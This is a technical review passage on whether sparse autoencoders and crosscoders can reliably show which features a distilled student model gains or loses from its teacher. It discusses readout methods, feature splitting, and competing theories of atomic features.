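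Repeating the comparison with new SAEs removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If every SAE of the student splits mathematics into the same four latents, the single mathematics latent will be missing, and the student will appear to have lost it in every run. Correcting this error requires matching the four latents as a group.

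## What studies of distilled models found, and whether granularity could explain it

Yu and colleagues directly tested what a student takes from its teacher. They concluded that on-policy distillation transfers no features and only changes how often the student uses features it already shares with the teacher. Other crosscoder studies of distilled models report new features, sometimes many. The studies used different models and crosscoders, and granularity errors could affect both findings.

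### One student, three teachers

In the three main settings, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions. One teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other two, Skywork and R1-7B, had about 7 billion parameters and 3,584 dimensions. The student made one pass over a collection of about 17,000 maths problems, and training pushed its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The accuracies are averages over three sets of competition problems:

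| Teacher | Student's accuracy before and after | Teacher's accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Latents the teacher dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 41.6%, 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% | 0 |
| Skywork | 41.6%, 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% | 42 |
| R1-7B | 41.6%, 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% | 30 |

For each setting, Yu and colleagues trained one BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents, with an average of 50 active per token. The crosscoders' training text was half reasoning traces and half general text. They explained 81–82% of the variance in the students' activations and 76–81% in the teachers'.

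### The swap readout

A crosscoder's joint firing strengths do not show which network makes a latent fire. Yu and colleagues show why feeding one student checkpoint into its own input and leaving the other student's input empty does not solve this problem.

Let $W_B$ and $W_O$ be the encoder matrices for the student before and after training, and define

$$S = W_B + W_O, \qquad N = \tfrac12(W_B - W_O).$$

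If $m$ is the mean of the two students' activations and $\delta$ their difference, the students' joint contribution to the encoder is

$$W_B h_B + W_O h_O = S\,m + N\,\delta.$$

The two students' activations are very similar, so $\delta$ is small, $N$ hardly affects the loss, and training leaves $N$ close to its random starting values. The size of $N$ relative to $S$ was about 0.5 before training and 0.52–0.61 after. Reading a student through its own input uses $W_B = \frac12 S + N$, which applies the random part, $N$, to the whole activation. The random part contributed as much as the learned part or more.

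The swap readout puts the same checkpoint $h_s$ into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's activation $h_T$ in place:

$$W_B h_s + W_O h_s + W_T h_T + b = S\,h_s + c(x), \qquad c(x) = W_T h_T + b.$$

$N$ cancels out. The teacher's term $c(x)$ is the same for both checkpoints, so a latent can start or stop firing only because the student's activation has changed. Yu and colleagues also rescale each checkpoint to the same average norm, because otherwise a student with larger activations overall would seem to use more features.

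### No latents gained or lost

No latent in any of the three settings met the test for a gain or loss, which is at least 10 firings in one checkpoint and none in the other.

Firing rates also changed little. About 15,000 latents per crosscoder fired at least 100 times in the two checkpoints together. The firing rate changed by less than 20% for 98.2% of these latents in the JustRL setting, 99.6% in Skywork and 99.4% in R1-7B. That leaves roughly 270 latents with larger changes in JustRL and 60–90 in each of the others.

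With JustRL as the teacher, many of the latents that changed most fired on words where a solution changes course. After training, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. In the teacher, the first fired 34% less often than in the original student, and the second 52% more often. With R1-7B as the teacher, none of the 50 most-changed latents fired on such words, but that student had hardly changed.

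Latents with more than half of their decoder norm in the teacher seemed to stay teacher-dominated. The student's average share of their norm was 0.19 both before and after training, and no latent's share changed by more than 0.015.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test excludes the cases that would have refuted it. If the student had fully acquired one of the teacher's features, the shares for that latent would be about 0 for the student before training, 0.5 for the student after training, and 0.5 for the teacher. The latent would not be among the 42 or the 30, because the teacher would no longer dominate it. The student's shares across the whole dictionary had the same distribution before and after training, which is more informative.

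Published examples of these latents include titles of works, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts. A student trained on maths problems is unlikely to acquire a feature for religious texts, regardless of what the method can pass on. These latents are also not strictly exclusive to the teacher. An average student share of 0.19 leaves 0.62 for the teacher, so after correction for width, the student's decoder vector was typically about 30% as long as the teacher's, above the usual 20% cut-off for an exclusive latent.

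No setting combined a teacher that had many exclusive latents with a student that learned most of what the teacher could do. The student learned the most from JustRL, which had no exclusive latents by this measure. With the two teachers that did have some, the student closed only 26% and 9% of the gap to the teacher.

### The warm-up and the intervention

Developers often precede on-policy distillation with a warm-up, in which the student trains briefly on solutions the teacher wrote. Yu and colleagues tested whether the warm-up supplies the features that on-policy distillation does not. They used a different pair of models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. On-policy distillation alone raised the student's accuracy from 9.7% to 17.6%, the warm-up alone to 18.9%, and the two together to 22.0%.

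The warm-up added no features either. In a crosscoder comparing the student before and after the warm-up, every latent had a relative decoder norm close to 0.5. In crosscoders comparing the student with the teacher, 24 latents had a teacher share above 0.8 before the warm-up and 25 after it.

Training changed how often latents fired. For each of 8,524 frequent latents, the researchers took the logarithm of the change in firing rate, once for the warm-up and once for on-policy distillation. A least-squares fit gave a slope of 0.46, so the warm-up moved the latents about half as far in distillation's direction as distillation itself later did. When the researchers rotated the warm-up's change to a random direction, the slope was −0.03. But 56% of the warm-up's change lay outside distillation's direction, even after they left out one extreme latent. Much of this part concerned the conversation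 format, the style of reasoning and mathematical notation, and it persisted through later distillation.

To test whether these changes affect accuracy, they intervened on the activations. At every token, they computed how much each latent's firing strength changed from before to after the warm-up and decoded these differences into a vector. They added this vector to the activations of the student that had no warm-up and subtracted it from the activations of the student that had one. As a control, they assigned the same differences to the wrong latents.

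| Student | Unmodified | Warm-up's change added or removed | Shuffled change added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 18.6% | 21.3% (added) | 15.9% |
| Warm-up, then distillation | 21.9% | 19.2% (removed) | 23.4% |

The 95% intervals for the two real changes run from +0.5 to +6.0 points and from −5.3 to −0.4 points, so both narrowly exclude zero. Both intervals for the shuffled changes include zero.

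This is good evidence that the change the crosscoder can express accounts for much of the warm-up's benefit, but not that the change involves only old features. To compute the vector, the researchers ran the student before the warm-up, the student after it and the teacher on the same text at every token. The modified student therefore received whatever the warmed-up student had computed by that point. If the warm-up had trained the student to distinguish two kinds of step, the vector could have encoded that distinction.

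### How the readout could miss a new distinction

A crosscoder can hide a finer distinction inside latents that look shared, and the swap readout doesn't fix this. If training in the refusal example does teach the student the distinction this time, the student's activation changes from $c$ on both kinds of refusal to $c+c_1$ for dangerous requests and $c+c_2$ for lack of knowledge, the same as the teacher's.

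Suppose the crosscoder has a latent for refusing dangerous requests, and that its encoder looks for $c+c_1$ in the teacher and, with the weight divided equally between the two inputs, in the student. The encoder then gives these values before the threshold:

| What the encoder reads | Dangerous request | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| All three networks, as in training | 3.5 | 2 |
| Swap readout, student before training | 3 | 2 |
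| Swap readout, student after training | 4 | 2 |

For the latent to work as intended in training, its threshold has to lie between 2 and 3.5. If it lies between 3 and 3.5, the swap readout correctly shows a gained latent. If it lies between 2 and 3, the latent fires on dangerous requests in both checkpoints, and the readout shows no gain, even though the student before training cannot distinguish the two kinds of refusal. That student's values of 3 and 2 differ only because of the teacher's input.

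Keeping the teacher's input fixed thus protects against false gains but can still miss real ones. In the JustRL setting, all three networks have the same width, so a simple check is to put the student's activation into all three inputs. Yu and colleagues did the equivalent for the teacher to measure its firing rates, but they do not report doing it for the student. With this check, the value before training in the example would fall to 2 on both kinds of refusal, and the latent would count as gained.

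The decoder test could also miss this case. The latent would write $c$ in the student before training and $c+c_1$ in the other two networks, giving shares of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. The limit of 0.015 would not apply, because it covers only latents that the teacher dominates, and no network dominates this one. A shift from 0.26 to 0.37 in a few of 32,768 latents would not show in a plot of the whole distribution.

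These are hand calculations. The real activations of the two student checkpoints differed by only 7–12% of their norm, so any new distinction must be weak or confined to a small share of tokens. Training on maths could well produce such distinctions, but the results don't show that it did.

The JustRL results show that the measured size of a change depends on granularity. Yu and colleagues report that a latent for "So" and "Therefore" fired 35% less often after training, but their appendix shows another latent for the same words that fired 34% more often. Together, the two fell from 42,733 firings to 39,393, a drop of only 8%. If the dictionary had a single latent for these words, that latent would probably have been among the 98% that barely changed. In the published examples, the latent that became more active fires near remarks that something is correct, so training may have changed the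 balance between two kinds of conclusion.

### What a fixed dictionary hides and what it prevents

Yu and colleagues analyzed every checkpoint with the same dictionary, which they had trained beforehand, so the granularity does not vary. This prevents the false differences that arise when two dictionaries split the same concept differently.

An experiment on compressed models shows how large those differences can be. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main matrices of Gemma 2 2B. They then compared two SAEs on the pruned model, one reused from the original model and one trained afresh on the pruned model. Both went through SAEBench's first-letter test at layer 12:

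| | Residual stream: reused | Residual stream: retrained | MLP output: reused | MLP output: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.750 |
| Absorption fraction | 0.106 | 0.355 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| Full absorption | 0.102 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| Mean split features | 1.15 | 2.39 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

In the residual stream, the two SAEs explained the pruned model about equally well but split the letters very differently. If a value of 1 means a single unsplit latent, the reused SAE had 30 latents for the 26 letters and the retrained SAE had 62. A researcher comparing the original model's SAE with the retrained one could have reported more than 30 gained features from these latents alone. The MLP output, which one of the layer's sublayers adds to the residual stream, showed no such increase.

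Gupte and colleagues describe the absorption scores as comparable, but 0.355 is more than three times 0.106. In one caption they also treat higher absorption as better, which contradicts their explanation that it harms interpretability. The retrained SAE had almost no full absorption but a high absorption fraction, which would happen if its general latents fired weakly instead of not firing at all. It is unclear whether pruning caused any of this, because the experiment had no SAE trained with the same recipe on the unpruned model.

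Pruning is also a much smaller change than distillation from a different network. A pruned model keeps the original's width and most of its directions. In distillation, an SAE trained on a teacher with 3,584 dimensions cannot be applied to a student with 1,536. The closest equivalent is to train an SAE on the student before distillation and apply it to the student afterward.

A fixed dictionary cannot add a latent for a new feature. The appendices of Yu and colleagues include one check for such features, which applies a crosscoder to the warmed-up student, a model it was not trained on. The crosscoder explained 75.5% of the variance in the student's activations before the warm-up and 75.6% after. If the warm-up had added strong, common features outside the dictionary, the explained variance should have fallen. This check would miss a rare feature, though. A feature that accounts for a tenth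 of the activation's variance on one token in 10,000 would change the total by about 0.001 percentage points.

All the crosscoders in the study had the same dictionary size, sparsity and random seed, so the study does not show whether using a dictionary with four times as many latents would also reveal no gains. It also has no positive control, meaning a student with a known new feature that the method ought to detect. Other work suggests that crosscoders often miss real changes. In about half of the fine-tuned models tested by Kassem and colleagues, none of the top three latents from a plain BatchTopK crosscoder captured the known change.

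### Why supervised fine-tuning seemed to add many features

Shi and colleagues found the opposite result for a different form of distillation. They trained copies of the same base model on the same maths problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on full solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, or reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. After supervised fine-tuning, a substantial number of latents had a relative decoder norm above 0.8, some close to 1. A smaller but noticeable group had norms close to 0 and had apparently been lost. Reinforcement learning produced few latents at either end. The pattern held for two Qwen models and for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

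Yu and colleagues attribute the difference from their own warm-up to the source of the solutions. A separate, stronger model wrote those used by Shi and colleagues, while the warm-up used solutions by the teacher that went on to score the student. But the two experiments differ in other ways too:

| | Shi and colleagues | Warm-up of Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Correct solutions to a set of 47,000 problems | 704 |
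| What training changed | All weights | Small add-on matrices (LoRA) |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |

Any of these could matter, but the sparsity rule is a particular concern because Minder and colleagues showed that an L1 penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one network. Shi and colleagues did not apply latent scaling or train a BatchTopK crosscoder, so the number of real gains among their latents is unknown.

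The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, since only one of the two training methods produced long tails under the same kind of crosscoder. Supervised fine-tuning probably changed the models more, partly because its learning rate was 50 times higher. But a larger change need not consist of new features. If fine-tuning changed where many existing concepts activate, latent decoupling could also have put latents at both ends of the scale.

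The models' behavior suggests that some losses were real. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6% to 30.1%. No experiment links that drop to the latents near 0, and a change in answering style could also have lowered the score.

Shi and colleagues also report that the 50 most exclusive latents stayed largely the same during supervised fine-tuning but kept changing under reinforcement learning. They trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and do not describe a step for matching latents between crosscoders. The reinforcement learning result may also be partly noise, because when hardly any latent is exclusive, the top 50 differ little in exclusivity from those ranked just below them, and small errors can reorder the list.

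Another result from Shi and colleagues has the problem that the swap readout was designed to solve. To find the latents behind the wider benefits of reinforcement learning, they encoded the base model and the trained model separately, each through its own part of the encoder, and selected the latents that differed most. If the two models are very similar, much of that difference could come from the random part of the encoder, and the same latents would then stand out on every task. They did find overlaps between tasks, the largest above 80%, and took this as a sign of general-purpose features.

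Their interventions offer some support for that reading. Setting these latents to zero in the trained models made 14–46% of the selected correct answers wrong, and amplifying them in the base models corrected 13–56% of the selected wrong ones. But they report no comparison with randomly chosen latents. On a four-option question, a model that switched from a wrong answer to another option at random would be right a third of the time.

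### Reasoning features in distilled models

Baek and Tegmark compared Qwen models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The latents most specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, where the model reconsiders its reasoning and often writes "wait", and one for checking a calculation. Adding a single latent's decoder vector could make a distilled model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", and adding another made it answer with less checking.

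Some of the latents most specific to the base models also fired in reasoning contexts. Baek and Tegmark suggest that these represent only the word "wait", because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. They may be right, but latent decoupling also produces latents for similar material at both ends of the scale, and they did not check their L1 crosscoder for it.

In the ablation test, removing reasoning latents lowered the distilled model's scores for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" but hardly affected the base model. This does not show that the base model lacks the concepts behind those latents, because the test covered only latents with a relative decoder norm above 0.5, which by definition write less into the base model. A smaller effect there is expected even for a concept that both models have.

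Baek and Tegmark also suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features, because the average relative norm was highest for the 14-billion-parameter model. But a general increase in activation size would also raise that average, even without new features.

The self-reflection feature may not be a single feature either. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained an L1 crosscoder on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on its base model. They estimated how much each of 32,768 latents raised or lowered the probability of "wait" as the next word, and studied the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Steering with different latents made the model start again, express uncertainty, recall unrelated facts or move to a conclusion.

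Both groups contained many shared latents. The group that raised the probability had no base-only latents, and the group that lowered it had more latents specific to the distilled model. Troitskii and colleagues warn that this sorting is imperfect because L1 crosscoders make errors. Whether distillation added one feature for self-reflection, several narrower ones or none depends on how the crosscoder divides the behavior and which latents pass further tests.

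These findings need not conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, because the studies began at different points. In their three main settings, Yu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest distilled model that Baek and Tegmark examined. If the first distillation created features for self-reflection and checking, the student already had them when on-policy distillation began.

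## What "gained" and "lost" can still mean

Studies of distilled models disagree partly because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues count latents that start or stop firing, while Shi and colleagues look at how each latent's decoder norm is split between two models. Better measurements would not fully resolve the disagreement, because different accurate descriptions of the same two networks can give different numbers of lost features.

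### Three counts for the same two networks

In the refusal example, the teacher writes $c+c_1$ or $c+c_2$, depending on the kind of refusal, and the student writes $c$ for both. Solutions A and B both reconstruct these vectors exactly. A crosscoder that learns solution A has two teacher-only latents, so the student seems to lack two features, while a crosscoder that learns solution B has no teacher-only latents, so the student seems to lack none. A researcher could also count dimensions without using a dictionary. The teacher's two vectors span a plane and the student's vector spans a line, so the student lacks one dimension.

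All three counts describe the same networks, and none contains a measurement error. Even the dimension count depends on which texts are used. If the texts also include plain refusals, on which the teacher's activation contains only $c$, the teacher's vectors span three dimensions and the student lacks two of them.

One statement is true however the researcher counts: the teacher's activations distinguish the two kinds of refusal, and the student's do not.

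### Four definitions of a lost feature

A lost feature is usually defined as a teacher-only latent. This definition is easy to apply and can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. But it requires a fixed dictionary and cut-off, and changing either can change the count. With Yu and colleagues' cut-off of half the decoder norm, for instance, a latent from solution B would count as teacher-dominated in a two-network crosscoder, where the teacher's share is 0.59. In their three-network crosscoders, the same latent would have norms of 1, 1 and 1.41, and the teacher's share would be 0.41, below the cut-off. Their firing-count test also depends on one particular dictionary.

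Comparing subspaces doesn't require a dictionary. If the networks have different widths, a researcher can fit a linear map from student to teacher, as in model stitching, and examine the errors. When the two kinds of refusal are equally common, the best prediction for both is $c+\frac12(c_1+c_2)$, and the errors are $\pm\frac12(c_1-c_2)$. These errors lie along a single direction, which represents the distinction that the student lacks. Fitting a map from teacher to student instead leaves no errors.

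Real activations are harder to compare this way. Noise gives every direction some variance, so the researcher needs a cut-off. Superposition is a bigger problem, because it lets a network gain features without gaining dimensions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction without changing the feature, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish this from a new feature. Comparing raw subspaces has the same weakness, though a fitted map can correct for a rotation.

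A third definition uses linear probes. The researcher labels some texts, trains a linear classifier on each network's activations, and compares the classifiers' accuracies on new texts. In the refusal example, a probe for refusal works on both networks. A probe along $c_1-c_2$ gives +1 and −1 for the two kinds of refusal in the teacher but 0 for both in the student, so it does no better than chance there. The student has therefore kept refusal but lacks the distinction between the two kinds, regardless of which features any dictionary contains.

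That independence disappears if the probe reads latents instead of activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes on single latents from SAEs of different sizes and found no consistent relationship between dictionary size and probe accuracy across eight datasets.

Probes also require someone to name the concept and label examples of it, and the wording of the examples matters. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for latents that identify a city's continent. They found no reliable ones at any dictionary size until they put each city name into a question about its continent. They tested single latents, but a probe on full activations could fail for the same reason.

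A probe may find information that the network never uses. The fourth definition therefore requires that changing the feature changes one network's behavior, while the equivalent change has no such effect on the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an SAE latent for confessing previous faults that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original has no representation that could steer it towards confessing.

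Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity between latents. They remove each latent's contribution from the activations, record how the output changes, and take the cosine between the changes over all texts. If the rest of the network acts as a fixed linear map $J$, the result is

$$s_{causal}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k),$$

where $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the decoder vectors. Two latents that never fire together score 0, even if they have the same effect when they do fire. Two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors can score as high as their activation similarity allows, if $J$ turns both vectors into the same change in output. The definition is for SAEs of the same network. But the outputs are scores over a vocabulary, so it could also work for a teacher and student of different widths that share a vocabulary.

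Causal tests need controls. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), removing selected features from PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images and text, lowered its score on a spatial-reasoning test by about 10%, while removing random features lowered it by only 0.5%. A looser selection rule produced larger drops, but it also lowered the model's score on general questions about images by 24–26%. Those removals had damaged the model as a whole, so the larger drops were not evidence that the removed features were for spatial reasoning.

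Comparing behavior and comparing activations can also lead to different conclusions. A student's activations at the layer under study might not distinguish between refusals made for different reasons, but the student might still explain each refusal correctly because later layers can compute the reason from the request.

| Definition | What the student lacks in the refusal example | What has to stay fixed | Survives a change of dictionary? | Requires a named concept? |
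|---|---|---|---|---|
| By latent | Two features (A) or none (B) | Dictionary, cut-off | No | No |
| By subspace | One dimension, or two with plain refusals | Texts, noise cut-off | Yes | No |
| By linear probe | The distinction between refusals | Labelled texts, layer, type of probe | Yes, if it reads activations | Yes |
| By causal effect | Depends on the later layers | Behavior, prompts, size of the change | Only if the direction comes from elsewhere | Yes, or at least a chosen behavior |

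### Evidence against basic units

Counting latents would be easier to defend if networks had a definite set of basic features and a good enough dictionary could find them. Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs do not find such a set. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent is novel, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, it is a reconstruction latent, which duplicates information the smaller SAE already had and can replace similar latents there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its decoder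 cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold.

They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE (43%) were novel relative to the smallest. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the suitable threshold was 0.4, so a latent with a best cosine similarity of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 small but not in Gemma 2 2B.

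Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that they were combinations, like the latents in solution B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents are atomic by training meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. The main meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 decoder vectors. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

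This is good evidence that many latents in the larger SAE combine simpler ones. They may not be only combinations, though, because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The remaining variance could include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

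### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues instead assume that basic features exist and work out what SAEs should then find. In their theory, each activation is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ atomic features. They prove that if the data contain every combination of $K$ atomic features in enough variety, no exact description uses fewer active latents than the atomic one. An exact description with a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active latents.

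Practical dictionaries have fewer than $M$ latents and are only approximate. For these, let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A near-optimal dictionary of $m$ latents with the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, it covers only about $\sqrt m$ atoms, up to a constant factor, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096.

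Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and matched their latents one to one, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger one | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) of latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents |
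| SAEs trained on different texts share latents | 26–59% shared, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large enough SAEs learn both general and specific features | Recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for word prefixes, places and species |

These rates are well above the baseline from principal components, but they leave many latents unmatched. At 32,768 latents, only 48% of Gemini latents and 39% of Nemotron latents had matches in both larger SAEs. Much of this mismatch is ordinary variation between training runs, since two Gemini SAEs of that size with different random seeds shared only 54% of their latents. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. The second result means that at least 41% of latents had no match when the training texts differed, so a teacher's SAE and a student's SAE need to be trained on the same texts.

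The third prediction concerns feature splitting directly. If the theory is right, a general feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should return in still larger ones. Peng and colleagues found this for words starting with "a" in Gemini. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on words with four longer prefixes:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
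| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, 128 per text. They therefore suspect that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active latents.

They explain the dip with an example about pets. With room for one latent, an SAE learns a mixture of pet, cat and dog. With room for two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", as in solution B. With room for three, it can learn pet, cat and dog separately, as in solution A.

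This seems to conflict with the calculation for the refusal example, in which sparsity favours B even when the dictionary has room for A. The results differ because Peng and colleagues assume the strengths of general and specific features vary freely. If the teacher writes $s\,c+t\,c_1$ with varying $s$ and $t$, one latent with the direction $c+c_1$ cannot reconstruct every combination, but two latents can. In the refusal example, both strengths are always 1, so one latent is enough. So whether a trained crosscoder would learn A or B depends partly on how much the strengths vary in real text.

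Even a dictionary that separates the features does not have unique directions. Peng and colleagues note that when a specific feature never occurs without a general one, some of the general direction can move between their latents. If the features have strengths $z$ and $z_1$, then for any $\lambda\ge0$

$$z\,c + z_1c_1 = (z+\lambda z_1)\,c + z_1(c_1-\lambda c).$$

Both latents still fire on the same texts as before. A crosscoder has the same freedom, since the specific latent can write $c_1-\lambda c$ in the teacher and $-\lambda c$ in the student while the student's reconstruction remains $z\,c$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the specific latent's student vector is 45% as long as its teacher vector. Its $\Delta_{norm}$ is 0.78 from the teacher's side, so it does not count as exclusive, even though it marks the distinction that the student lacks. An L1 penalty favours $\lambda=0$, but BatchTopK's loss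 does not. A claim about when a latent fires is therefore safer than one about its decoder norms.

### How far the two positions conflict

Much of the evidence from Leask and colleagues fits the atomic theory, which also predicts that larger SAEs will contain features that smaller ones lack. The theory predicts combined latents when too few can be active. Leask and colleagues' SAEs grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44, so combined latents are to be expected in the largest ones. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128.

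Peng and colleagues expect stable atoms given enough latents and the right sparsity, while Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size gives a unique and complete set. Training a meta-SAE on the largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues would test this directly, because there should be much less for it to break down if Peng and colleagues are right. Their view gets some support from latents for prefixes starting with "a", whose median decoder cosine fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072. But the number of active latents also doubled, so it is unclear whether that or the larger dictionary was responsible.

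The theory also depends on assumptions that nobody has verified for language models. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many dictionaries can give the same reconstruction, and that a unique dictionary requires strong conditions. For example, if up to $m$ latents can be active at once, any $2m$ decoder vectors must be linearly independent. A dictionary with latents for $c$, $c_1$ and $c+c_1$ violates this condition for $m=2$, and can describe the same refusal with one latent or two. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow a unique description. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies optimal dictionaries without assuming that the data consist of sparse atoms. Without that assumption, a best dictionary can still exist, but its latents need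 not be basic units of the network.

The comparison between the two embedding models is the most relevant result for teacher and student. Their largest SAEs had about 11,000 matching latents at an activation correlation of 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary, and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. These are lower bounds, because the search considered only a shortlist of partners for each latent. Thousands of matches between separately developed models support the idea of common features, but the other 92% of latents are not necessarily exclusive to one model. Peng and colleagues have not tested the theory on residual streams, which most crosscoder studies use.

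### Wording a claim that others can check

Two researchers could train different crosscoders on the same teacher and student, and one could find that distillation removed two features while the other finds none missing. Both could be right, so a claim about lost features can be checked only if it is reported with the dictionary's design, its size and the average number of active latents. The report also has to include the score and threshold that make a latent exclusive, the texts used to train the dictionary, the texts used to count latents, and a baseline from the same procedure.

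The researcher should also list every dictionary size tried, including those at which the claim failed. A failure at one size does not refute the claim, because a latent can disappear and return, as the one for "a" did. Varying the number of active latents is also useful, since too low a limit may cause such gaps.

A claim that includes a percentage needs a confidence interval. For their transport comparisons, Suvorikova and colleagues treat each document, not each token, as one observation, and they choose what to report before looking at the evaluation texts. They also widen the intervals when there are several claims. For 20 claims with joint 95% coverage, each interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 2.0. These intervals treat the trained dictionaries as fixed, so repeated training runs are still necessary.

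With invented figures, a claim about the refusal example might read:

> We trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, three times each, on the same 200 million tokens of web text and chat logs, with an average of 100 latents active per token. In eight of the nine crosscoders, a latent that fires on refusals of dangerous requests had a student decoder vector less than a fifth as long as its teacher vector. No latent met this threshold when we compared the teacher with a copy of itself. On 2,000 new refusals, a linear probe distinguished refusals of dangerous requests from refusals due to lack of knowledge with 95% accuracy in the teacher and 52% in the student (chance is 50%).

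The crosscoder and probe results support separate claims. If another team's crosscoder learned solution B, the crosscoder result would fail to replicate, but the probe result could still hold. The probe result justifies only the conclusion that this layer of the student does not linearly encode the distinction on these texts. To claim that the student can no longer act on the distinction, the researcher would have to test its behavior.
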